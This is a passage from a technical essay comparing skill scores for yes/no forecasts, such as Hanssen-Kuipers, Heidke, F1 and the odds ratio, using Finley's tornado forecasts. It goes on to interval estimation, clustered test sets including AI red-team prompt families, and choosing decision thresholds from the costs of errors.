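His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, because 72% of the warnings that he withdrew would have been false alarms. He would also have missed 14 more tornadoes. HK falls from 0.523 to 0.261. Withdrawing 49% of the warnings at random reduces both H and F by 49%, so their difference shrinks by 49% as well. (That gives 0.267, and Stephenson's 0.261 comes from rounding the counts to whole numbers.)

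Adding warnings at random does not help either. If Finley had changed a tenth of his "no tornado" forecasts to "tornado" at random, the share of tornadoes missed (1 − H) and the share of other cases given no warning (1 − F) would both have shrunk by a tenth. HK is the second share minus the first, so it would also have shrunk by a tenth.

The odds ratio skill score falls only from 0.957 to 0.931 when Finley withdraws half his warnings. Stephenson counts this as an advantage, because small changes in how often a model forecasts the event have little effect on the score. But Finley would also lose half his hits, and a drop of less than 3% in the score gives a forecaster little reason to avoid that loss.

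HK does not prevent deliberate hedging. Forecasters maximize it by saying yes whenever they think the event is more likely than its base rate, so Finley would have had to forecast a tornado in any district where he thought the chance was above 1.8%. Hogan and colleagues note that equitability does not guarantee protection against such hedging. They also mention a 1998 study by C. Marzban, who examined several scores, including HK, and found that all of them could reward forecasting the event too often or too rarely.

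### The scores compared

F. Woodcock argued in 1976 that only error-free forecasts should get the top score. The odds ratio skill score doesn't meet this requirement, since it gives its top score of 1 to any forecaster with no misses or no false alarms. Stephenson replied that an empty cell makes the standard error of the log odds ratio infinite, so anyone who tests the score for statistical significance would disregard the 1. This is true, but the significance test has to be reported along with the score.

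In the table below, "hedging" means random changes to forecasts that beat chance.

| Score | Same for all guessers | Free of the base rate | Same after swapping labels | Hedging never helps | Top score only without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heidke | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gilbert | Large samples only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clayton, Matthews | Yes, but undefined for constant forecasts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
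| Odds ratio skill score | Large samples only, and undefined for constant forecasts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical success index, F1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

HK is the only score with a yes in every column, but no column covers how much harm each kind of error does or how many warnings come true.

### The argument that only HK will do

Ebert and Milne propose three constraints on a measure of skill for forecasts of events that are both rare and severe, such as tornadoes and avalanches. They argue that HK is the only score in the forecasting literature that meets all three, but leave open whether there should be further constraints.

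The first constraint is that the score corrects for chance, which rules out accuracy. F1 and the critical success index are less clear-cut. Each is higher than its own chance value exactly when the forecasts beat chance, but that chance value varies with the base rate. If a random forecaster says yes as often as events occur, their F1 will be about equal to the base rate. An F1 of 0.4 is therefore excellent when 2% of cases are events and worse than guessing when 50% are, so a reader can't interpret it without knowing the base rate.

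The second constraint is that the score must have the right "direction of fit", an idea that Ebert and Milne take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. Ebert and Milne think forecasters are like the detective because their forecasts are supposed to match the weather. A score should therefore take the events as given and measure how many of them the forecaster predicted, as HK does. Clayton's score does the reverse, and F1 mixes the two directions.

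The third constraint is that misses count for more than false alarms, because failing to forecast a severe event is usually worse than issuing a false warning. Ebert and Milne illustrate this with two imaginary forecasts, A and B, which both have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. HK is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B, while Clayton's score is 0.498 for A and 0.823 for B. Heidke's score is 0.619 for both, because swapping false alarms and misses does not change its formula.

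### Does HK weight errors correctly?

The example is less damaging to Heidke's score than it looks, because A and B did not face the same weather. A had 5 hits and 1 miss, so there were 6 events. B had 5 hits and 5 misses, so there were 10. Ebert and Milne themselves insist on holding the events fixed when asking how a forecaster could have done better. Consider a third forecaster, C, who faces B's 10 events but makes A's errors:

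| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | HK | Heidke | F1 | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.823 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.498 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 | 500 | 0.498 | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.823 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1 | 496 | 0.890 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.641 |

C and B have the same accuracy on the same events, but C gets a higher Heidke score and a higher F1. Anyone who avoids a miss also gains a hit, which raises these scores. Ebert and Milne prove a similar result in an appendix. When events are less common than non-events, an extra miss lowers Heidke's score by more than an extra false alarm does. They concede that Heidke's score therefore "provides the right incentive". All three scores favour the forecaster with fewer misses, but HK does so most strongly.

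How much HK penalizes a miss relative to a false alarm depends entirely on the base rate. Because HK divides misses by the number of events and false alarms by the number of non-events, one of Finley's misses counts as much as 54 false alarms. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer, it would have counted as much as about 550, although a missed tornado would have done no more damage. Ebert and Milne call this weighting principled, but a rare event is not necessarily a severe one. They admit that the weighting would become a liability for severe events that are common. If 80% of cases were events, a miss would count only a quarter as much as a false alarm.

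The weighting can also lead to odd choices when events are rare. Suppose that there are 100 events in a million cases, and compare two forecasters:

- The first catches 95 events and raises 49,995 false alarms, for an HK of 0.90.
- The second catches 85 events and raises 100 false alarms, for an HK of 0.85.

The first forecaster has the higher HK score, although its 10 extra hits come with almost 50,000 extra false alarms. The second has the higher F1 score, 0.60 to 0.004. The first might be better if people die when an event is missed and a false alarm takes a second to check, but the second is surely better if every warning closes a highway. HK ranks the forecasters the same way in both situations because it doesn't account for the consequences of misses and false alarms.

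Stephenson considers it a weakness of HK that false alarms hardly affect the score when correct negatives are very numerous.

Ebert and Milne acknowledge the problem of too many warnings but treat it as a separate issue. They say the acceptable amount of overforecasting depends on the kind of event and on how warnings affect people's behaviour and trust. They also suggest using accuracy to break ties between forecasts with the same HK. This would rarely help, because two forecasts seldom have exactly the same HK, and those in the example above do not.

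Ebert and Milne have a deeper disagreement with Stephenson about what skill means. Ebert and Milne say they are concerned with the quality of forecasts (how well forecasts match the observations), not their value to users. But they justify the third constraint by saying that misses have worse consequences, which concerns value. Stephenson separates quality from value and would not let a skill score depend on which outcome matters more, so on his view the third constraint should not be part of a definition of skill. It seems better to state how bad each kind of error is, and choose a threshold accordingly, than to use the base rate as a proxy.

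### The case for scores based on precision

Many meteorologists still use scores that Ebert and Milne reject. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026), for example, lists the critical success index among the scores familiar to operational forecasters. There are good reasons to use precision, or a score that includes it.

A team that has to investigate every alarm can work out from precision, but not from HK, how much of its work will be wasted. Forecasters can improve their precision by dropping the warnings that are least likely to come true, which makes the forecasts fit the world better. Ebert and Milne would object that precision has the wrong direction of fit, as if the weather had to change to match the forecasts, but dropping weak warnings changes only the forecasts. In 1884 Henry Farquhar objected to multiplying HK by what is now called Clayton's score, but he thought that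 either could be used alone "with perfect propriety".

Another reason, already given for the critical success index, is that correct negatives are sometimes impossible to count. Ebert and Milne quote Jolliffe, who defended F1 in 2016 for cases where the number of correct negatives is unknown, hard to define, or so large that it dominates most other scores. They reply that without this number it is doubtful or impossible to say whether the forecasts beat chance, and that if the number is enormous, nearly any forecaster with a hit will beat chance. They consider such scores useful only when the correct negatives are unknown or ill-defined, which they say is unusual for rare and severe events. Stephenson, however, thinks such situations are common, and that the critical success index can be useful in them if the forecaster also reports how often the event occurs.

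Ebert and Milne's reply also leaves out something that weakens their first constraint. As correct negatives increase and the other three counts stay the same, the hits expected by chance shrink towards zero, and the correction for chance disappears. Each corrected score then turns into an uncorrected one:

| With correction for chance | Finley | As correct negatives grow, it becomes | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
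| Heidke | 0.355 | F1 | 0.371 |
| Gilbert | 0.216 | Critical success index | 0.228 |
| Clayton | 0.271 | Precision | 0.280 |
| HK | 0.523 | Hit rate | 0.549 |

F1 doesn't correct for chance. This matters a great deal when half of the cases are events, as in the example where saying yes to everything beat a skilled forecaster, but very little for Finley's tornadoes, which were rare. Ebert and Milne designed their constraints for rare events, where the main choice is between HK, which emphasizes the hit rate, and the other scores, which give more weight to false alarms.

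### When events become very rare

As events become rarer, most scores approach zero or another fixed value whether the forecasts are good or bad. Hogan and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Stephenson and others showing that almost all scores are "degenerate" in this way, including every score that is a weighted sum of the counts.

Scores that include precision approach zero as events become rarer because, if F stays fixed, false alarms vastly outnumber hits, as the table of base rates above shows. HK doesn't change in that table, but it usually approaches zero too, for a different reason. Forecasters who move from ordinary storms to extreme ones normally issue fewer warnings, which lowers F, and tend to miss a larger share of the events, which lowers H. If both rates approach zero, so does the difference between them.

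The following numbers are invented to show the pattern:

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | H/F | HK | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.333 |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.333 |

A warning is 10 times more likely before an event than before a non-event in the first row and 1,000 times more likely in the last, yet HK drops to almost zero. Two forecasting methods with very different abilities could both have an HK of about 0.001, which would make them hard to compare.

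C. A. T. Ferro and Stephenson proposed the extremal dependence index in 2011 to deal with this. Zhao and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

Because it uses logarithms, the index compares how quickly the two rates approach zero rather than how far apart they are. If the hit rate is written as a power of the false alarm rate, H = Fʳ, the index equals (1 − r)/(1 + r). Random forecasts have H equal to F, so r is 1 and the index is 0. In every row of the table, the hit rate is the square root of the false alarm rate, so r is one half and the index is one third.

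The index changes if the labels are swapped, so Ferro and Stephenson also proposed a symmetric version:

$$\text{SEDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H + \ln(1-H) - \ln(1-F)}{\ln F + \ln H + \ln(1-H) + \ln(1-F)}$$

Its numerator is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio. Finley's forecasts score 0.717 on the first index and 0.753 on the symmetric one.

Both indices have drawbacks. When a forecaster catches every event, H is 1 and the first index is also 1, even with false alarms in 99% of the other cases. The symmetric index approaches 1 in the same situation. Neither formula can be calculated directly if there are no hits or no false alarms, which is quite likely when events are rare and the sample is small. The forecaster in the last row of the table misses 999 out of every 1,000 events, yet the index stays at one third. HK shows this problem more clearly because it drops towards zero. The indices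 are useful for comparing methods on very rare events, but only alongside the hit rate.

### When the cases become harder

Zhao and colleagues recommend using scores that don't depend on the base rate to compare forecasts across regions or periods that differ in how common extremes are. This works only if H and F stay the same, and they might not, for several reasons.

Skill scores for solar flare forecasts change with how the event is defined. In *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I*, Barnes, Leka and colleagues (2016) tested several methods on the same 12,965 daily images of active regions on the Sun. They used three definitions of the event: at least one flare of class C1.0 or above within 24 hours, which followed 20.1% of the images; M1.0 or above within 12 hours, which followed 3.1%; and M5.0 or above within 12 hours, which followed 0.7%. Most methods scored higher on the smaller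 flares. For flares of M1.0 and above, none did much better than a forecast based on the base rate alone. It is hard to say how much of the decline comes from the score formulas and how much from larger flares being harder to predict, especially since the time window also changed.

The hit rate H can change even if the base rate does not. Suppose a forecaster catches 90% of easy events and 20% of hard ones. If 80 out of 100 events are easy, H is 76%. If only 20 are easy, H is 34%. With a false alarm rate of 5% in both cases, HK drops from 0.71 to 0.29, although the forecaster is no worse at predicting either kind of event.

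Adding easy non-events has the opposite effect. A forecaster who catches 90% of events and raises false alarms in 300 out of 1,000 difficult non-events has an HK of 0.60. If an evaluator adds 9,000 non-events so obvious that the forecaster never gives a warning for them, the false alarm rate falls to 3% and HK rises to 0.87. An evaluator could do this on purpose to make a forecaster look good.

Scores that don't depend on the base rate are useful when events are rare. If an event occurs in one case in 1,000, an evaluator can build a test set in which half the cases are events, to have enough of them to measure H. The measured H, F and HK will also apply in real use, as long as the test events resemble real events and the test non-events resemble real non-events. Precision and F1 will not, but the evaluator can recalculate them from H, F and the real base rate. If the test events are mostly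 blatant and real ones are subtle, H will be too high, and using a different formula will not correct it.

Pooling cases from different sources can also inflate a score. Suppose two regions have 1,000 cases each, one with 200 events and the other with 10. A forecaster who always says yes in the first region and always says no in the second has an HK of zero in each. Combining the regions gives 200 hits, 800 false alarms, 10 misses and 990 correct negatives. H is then 0.952, F is 0.447 and HK is 0.505, almost as high as Finley's. Scoring the regions separately makes it clear that the forecaster knew only which region had more events.

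## Estimating how uncertain a score is

Finley's HK of 0.523 is based on 51 tornado cases from one spring. Another spring would have brought different storms, and a forecaster with the same ability would have got a different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. Without it, we can't tell whether one forecaster outscored another through skill or luck.

### The standard error of HK

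A rate p measured on N independent cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. H comes only from the events and F only from the non-events, so a chance error in one does not affect the other. The variance of their difference is therefore the sum of their variances, and the standard error is its square root:

$$\text{SE(HK)} = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{a+c} + \frac{F(1-F)}{b+d}}$$

For Finley's forecasts, the first term is 0.00485 and the second is 0.00001, so the standard error is 0.070. (Stephenson gives the same formula but reports 0.069.) The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 0.39 to 0.66. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the first term, because there were only 51 tornadoes. If Finley had ten times as many cases without a tornado, the standard error would still be 0.070.

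For the odds ratio, Stephenson works with the natural logarithm, which has a simple standard error:

$$\text{SE(log odds ratio)} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}$$

Finley's log odds ratio is 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31. Both this and HK are many standard errors above zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the association between his forecasts and the outcomes. The strength of that association is much less certain. Converting the 95% interval back from the log scale gives an odds ratio between 25 and 82. On the scale of the odds ratio skill score, the same interval runs from 0.92 to 0.98, which looks precise only because all strong associations score just below 1 on that scale.

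The smallest counts contribute most of the variance in this formula too. The hits and misses account for 85% of it, and the 2,680 correct negatives for less than half a percent.

### How many events a test needs

Suppose an evaluator expects a hit rate of about 0.8 and wants its standard error to be no more than 0.05. The number of events needed is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 64. If the base rate is 1%, the evaluator has to label about 6,400 random cases to find them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases, or about 25,600.

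Enriched sampling avoids most of this work by including a higher proportion of events than a random sample would. With 64 events, 200 non-events and a false alarm rate of 5%, the standard error of HK is 0.052, compared with 0.050 for the 6,400 random cases.

Enrichment does not affect H and F, but precision has to be recomputed for the real base rate. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the recomputed value. It works with the log odds of precision, ln(precision/(1 − precision)), which keeps the interval between 0 and 1:

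$$\text{variance} = \frac{1-H}{H}\cdot\frac{1}{a+c} + \frac{1-F}{F}\cdot\frac{1}{b+d}$$

The table below applies it to a classifier with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, used where 1% of cases are events. Its precision there is 14%.

| Test set | Precision in the test set | Standard error of HK | 95% interval for precision in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 events, 100 non-events | 94% | 0.046 | 6% to 28% |
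| 100 events, 1,000 non-events | 62% | 0.041 | 11% to 18% |
| 100 events, 9,900 non-events (random sampling) | 14% | 0.040 | 12% to 16% |

The extra non-events barely reduce the uncertainty in HK, but they greatly reduce the uncertainty in precision. In the balanced set the classifier raises only five false alarms, and that small count causes almost all the uncertainty in precision. An evaluator who needs to know what fraction of warnings will be right should therefore collect far more non-events than events.

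The formula also treats the base rate as known, which it seldom is. Ying and colleagues used a study of eye disease in premature infants, where the share of infants with severe disease ranged from 8.8% to 29.7% between hospital units. They calculated precision for base rates from 5% to 30%. With their hit rate of 83.7% and false alarm rate of 13.2%, precision rises from 25% at the lowest base rate to 73% at the highest.

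Enriching a sample according to the *forecast* has the opposite effect. Suppose someone checks the outcomes of all 100 of Finley's tornado forecasts but only a random tenth of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado. The expected counts are 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 2.3 misses and 268 correct negatives. Precision is still 28%, but H rises from 55% to 92% and F from 2.6% to 21%, so HK is 0.71. Reviewers of AI outputs create the same distortion when they check every flagged output and only a few of the others. If they check a random tenth of the unflagged outputs, multiplying the counts from that group by ten corrects the distortion, though an estimate based on two or three misses will be very rough.

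### Few events, and rates near 0 or 1

The interval of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the measured rate varies around the true one in the shape of a normal curve. This assumption works for large samples, but Ying and colleagues suggest distrusting it when Np(1 − p) is below 5. The value is 12.6 for Finley's hit rate, but only 1.8 for a grader that catches 18 of 20 harmful outputs.

If the grader catches all 20, the formula breaks down completely. H is 1, so H(1 − H) is 0 and so is the standard error. Other methods give more sensible answers:

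| Method | 95% interval for H after 20 hits in 20 events |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 84% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. For example, a true rate of 84% has a standard error of 8.2 points on 20 cases. A measured rate of 100% is just under 1.96 standard errors away, so its interval includes 84%.

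The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives an upper limit on how common a harm could be when testers have seen none. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they tend to be wider than necessary.

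The bootstrap draws many new samples of the same size from the observed cases, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The bootstrap is convenient for scores with no simple standard error, such as F1. But if all 20 observed events were hits, no resample can contain a miss, so the interval for the hit rate shrinks to exactly 100% even though the true rate may be lower.

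Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well even with very few questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Miller assumes a large number of questions and Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation when there are thousands. For HK, which advice applies depends on the number of events, so a benchmark with 5,000 cases but only 30 events is a small sample.

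HK needs an interval that combines two rates. Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, does this by a method called square-and-add. For the lower limit:

1. Find the distance from H down to its lower Wilson limit.
2. Find the distance from F up to its upper Wilson limit.
3. Square both distances, add them, take the square root and subtract the result from HK.

The upper limit uses the other two Wilson limits in the same way. For Finley's forecasts, the resulting interval is 0.39 to 0.65, almost the same as the simple interval. For a grader that catches all 20 events and raises no false alarms on 20 non-events, the interval is 0.77 to 1, whereas the simple interval would be just the point 1.

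Shan compared the square-and-add method with a bootstrap that adds about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to each group. With 20 cases per group and a true HK of 0.9, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value in 0.0% of simulated samples. One reason is that the imaginary cases keep the estimate from rising above 0.84 in samples this small. The square-and-add intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide.

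For F1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend adding 1 to each of the four counts, drawing a few thousand sets of cell probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts as its parameters, and calculating the score for each set. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The same draws can be used to calculate intervals for HK or Matthews. In their main simulations of F1, events made up half of the cases on average, so the results are less reassuring for rare events.

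### Cases that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Finley's were not, because one storm system can bring tornadoes to several districts on the same day. The true standard error of his score is therefore probably larger than 0.070.

AI test sets often have this problem because their builders write a few templates and vary the wording. A grader that misjudges one prompt from a template is likely to misjudge the others. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

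$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The 1 is the variance each prompt would contribute alone, and (m − 1)ρ is the variance added by its correlation with the other m − 1 prompts. The variance is unchanged if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, a family provides no more information than a single prompt.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses an example with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, which makes the design effect 3.4. A thousand such prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.84 times what it would be if the prompts were independent. If the 64 events in the earlier example came in families like these, the evaluator would need about 218 events for the same precision.

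Correlations in real evaluations can be higher than 0.1. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions each asked in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 by the formula above. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

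Ignoring clustering understates uncertainty less when the clusters are small. In the study of premature infants, each infant contributed two eyes, and treating the eyes as independent gave an interval for the hit rate 22.4 points wide. Ying and colleagues got an interval of 23.9 points with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples infants and keeps both eyes of each infant together. An evaluator can resample prompt families in the same way. This also handles families that contain both events and non-events, where a badly chosen template might raise H and F together. The method still needs a reasonable number of families, because a sample of only four templates gives little information about how others would behave.

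Repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster too. Miller advises averaging the answers to each prompt, then calculating the standard error across those averages. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

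Kaur shows how easily published results can obscure whether a rate refers to prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so their share cannot be calculated. Kaur also warns against dividing the sample size by the design effect and putting the result into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A model that includes the correlation between responses to the same prompt, such as the beta-binomial, is better.

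### Choosing the threshold on the test data

So far we have assumed that the threshold was fixed before the test. Evaluators often try every threshold, choose the one with the highest HK and report that HK. This overstates the score, because the highest measured value is usually high partly by luck. Suppose ten thresholds have the same true HK, and their measured values have independent errors with a standard error of 0.07. The highest of the ten will be about 0.11 too high on average. In practice, the thresholds are scored on the same cases, so their errors are correlated and the overstatement is smaller.

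Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect on real data. They treated 44,503 people who had completed a depression questionnaire as a whole population, about 10% of whom had major depression. The best threshold in this population was a score of 8, with an HK of 0.624. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes and chose the best threshold in each sample. Adding their average errors for the two rates gives the error in HK:

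| People per sample | Error in HK, threshold chosen on the sample | Error in HK, threshold fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.070 | −0.007 |
| 200 | +0.046 | +0.001 |
| 500 | +0.022 | +0.001 |
| 1,000 | +0.012 | −0.001 |

Most of the error was in the hit rate, because a sample of 100 contained only about 10 people with depression. The chosen threshold ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of that size. The table also understates the problem, because Levis and colleagues compared each sample's result with the best HK in the population, and any threshold other than 8 would have a lower HK than that on new people.

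The chosen threshold can be unstable even when the score is stable. *Beyond Modified Transudates* (2026) evaluates a blood analyser's index for a viral disease in cats. Thresholds of 6.3 and 7.54 gave the same HK of 0.859, but the best threshold fell anywhere from 3.62 to 17.42 in 95% of 3,000 bootstrap samples.

Choosing the threshold on one set of labeled cases and measuring HK on a held-out set avoids overstating the score. *A downsampling strategy to assess the predictive value of radiomic features* (2019) uses this design for measurements taken from medical scans. Across fifty runs, it compares the HK on the patients used to choose the threshold with the HK at the same threshold on other patients. The difference is the amount by which the first HK is overstated. A threshold tuned to reach a particular false alarm rate needs the same check.

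Holding out cases makes the final score less certain. Splitting 64 events in half leaves 32 for that score, and the standard error due to the events rises from 0.050 to 0.071. The split also has to keep each prompt family on one side, or the held-out prompts will be near copies of those used for tuning. The held-out cases can be used only once, because an evaluator who moves the threshold after seeing their score and then scores them again is tuning on the test data.

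## Setting a threshold from the base rate and the costs of errors

Tuning a threshold for the highest HK makes sense only if HK is the right measure to maximize. A threshold determines when someone acts, for example by closing a road, taking a biopsy or blocking a chatbot's answer. The best threshold depends on how the cost of acting unnecessarily compares with the cost of failing to act when action is needed.

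### The rule for a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives each case a calibrated probability p, meaning that the event occurs in 30% of the cases given 30%, and likewise for every other value of p. Let C_FP be the extra cost of a false alarm and C_FN the extra cost of a miss, each compared with making the right decision in the same case.

Someone who acts risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP. Someone who does nothing risks a miss, at an expected cost of pC_FN. Acting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second:

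$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

Here R is the cost ratio, C_FN/C_FP. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if a miss costs 999 times as much, it is 0.1%. The base rate does not appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

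Meteorologists usually write the rule in terms of a cost C and a loss L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes the model behind this notation, which dates from the early twentieth century. A road authority pays C to grit the roads, whether or not ice forms, and loses L if ice forms on roads that it has not gritted. A false alarm costs C more than a correct negative. A miss costs L − C more than a hit, because the authority would have paid for the grit in any case. Putting these into the rule gives

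$$\frac{C}{C+(L-C)} = \frac{C}{L}$$

So the cost-loss ratio is the threshold. Richardson lists estimates from earlier studies: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. At a ratio of 0.125, a miss costs seven times as much as a false alarm, so the authority should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight.

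The cost of a miss should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg give the example of a drug that reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. Patients should take it if their risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A less effective remedy therefore calls for a higher threshold, however harmful the event is.

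The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong, even when they rank the cases well. Dividing every probability by ten leaves the ROC curve unchanged, but a doctor would then tell a man with a 40% risk of cancer that his risk was 4%, and he might refuse a biopsy he needs. Richardson's remedy is to relabel the forecasts using past results. If the event followed 20% of the forecasts that gave it a 30% chance, users should read "30%" as 20%.

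### The rule for a raw score

Many classifiers produce a score that is not a probability. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the share of events that receive a given score, divided by the share of non-events that receive it. Bayes' theorem, in terms of odds, states that

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The cost rule requires the odds on the left to be greater than C_FP/C_FN. Rearranging, one should act when

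$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

With a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 10, the minimum likelihood ratio for a yes forecast is 99/10, so the score must be at least 9.9 times as common among events as among non-events. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, the rule gives a single cut-off.

The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve. Lowering the cut-off a little adds the events at that score to H and the non-events at that score to F, and the slope is the increase in H divided by the increase in F. Near the bottom left of a good curve, each extra false alarm comes with many extra hits, but that number falls as the curve flattens. The rule sets the slope below which the extra hits no longer justify the extra false alarms.

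This form of the rule is useful when the base rate in the test data differs from the one in real use. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a classifier on a set in which half the cases are events. The odds in that set equal the likelihood ratio, so a likelihood ratio of 9.9 appears as a probability of 91%. If 1% of real cases are events, the same score corresponds to a probability of 9.1%, which is the threshold for a cost ratio of 10. An evaluator who forgot to convert and acted at 9.1% on the old scale would act on cases with a real probability as low as 0.1%.

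### The threshold hidden in each score

Instead of estimating the costs of errors, people often pick the threshold that maximizes some score. This implicitly assigns a cost to each kind of error. You can work out these costs by taking one more case, with probability p, and checking whether changing its forecast from no to yes would raise the score.

For accuracy, the change helps if the event is more likely than not, so the threshold is one half. For HK, the change raises H by p/(nπ) on average, because there are nπ events, and it raises F by (1 − p)/(n(1 − π)). HK therefore rises if

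$$\frac{p}{\pi} > \frac{1-p}{1-\pi} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \pi$$

*Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) traces this result to a 1979 paper by Mason. For a raw score, the equivalent rule is to act whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1.

F1 and the Heidke score are fractions, and the extra yes changes both the top and the bottom. A fraction increases when the amount added to the top, divided by the amount added to the bottom, is greater than the fraction. In F1, which is 2a/(2a + b + c), an extra yes adds 2p to the top on average and always adds 1 to the bottom. F1 therefore rises if 2p > F1, or p > F1/2. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derives the same threshold. For the critical success index (CSI), *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and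 Khanarmuei, 2023) gives a threshold of CSI/(1 + CSI). This equals F1/2, as expected, because the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order.

For the Heidke score, let q be the share of cases with a yes forecast. Dividing the counts by n gives

$$\text{Heidke} = \frac{2(a/n - q\pi)}{q+\pi-2q\pi}$$

One more yes forecast raises q by 1/n. This adds 2(p − π)/n to the numerator of the Heidke score and (1 − 2π)/n to the denominator, so the score rises if p is greater than π + Heidke × (1 − 2π)/2.

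| Score to maximize | Act when p is above | Cost ratio for which this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1 |
| HK | π | (1 − π)/π |
| Heidke | π + Heidke × (1 − 2π)/2 | Depends on π and on the highest Heidke score |
| F1 or critical success index | F1/2 | (2 − F1)/F1 |

F1 and Heidke are strange guides to action because their thresholds depend on the highest score that the classifier can reach. If the best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10% and a miss counts as much as 9 false alarms. If the classifier improves until its best F1 is 0.8, the threshold rises to 40% and a miss counts as much as 1.5 false alarms, although a miss does the same harm as before.

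At the other extreme, a useless classifier gives every case the probability π. Flagging every case then gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The threshold is half of that, π/(1 + π), which is less than π, so every case passes. Lipton and colleagues prove that flagging everything is the best policy for F1 here, and they call this undesirable when events are rare.

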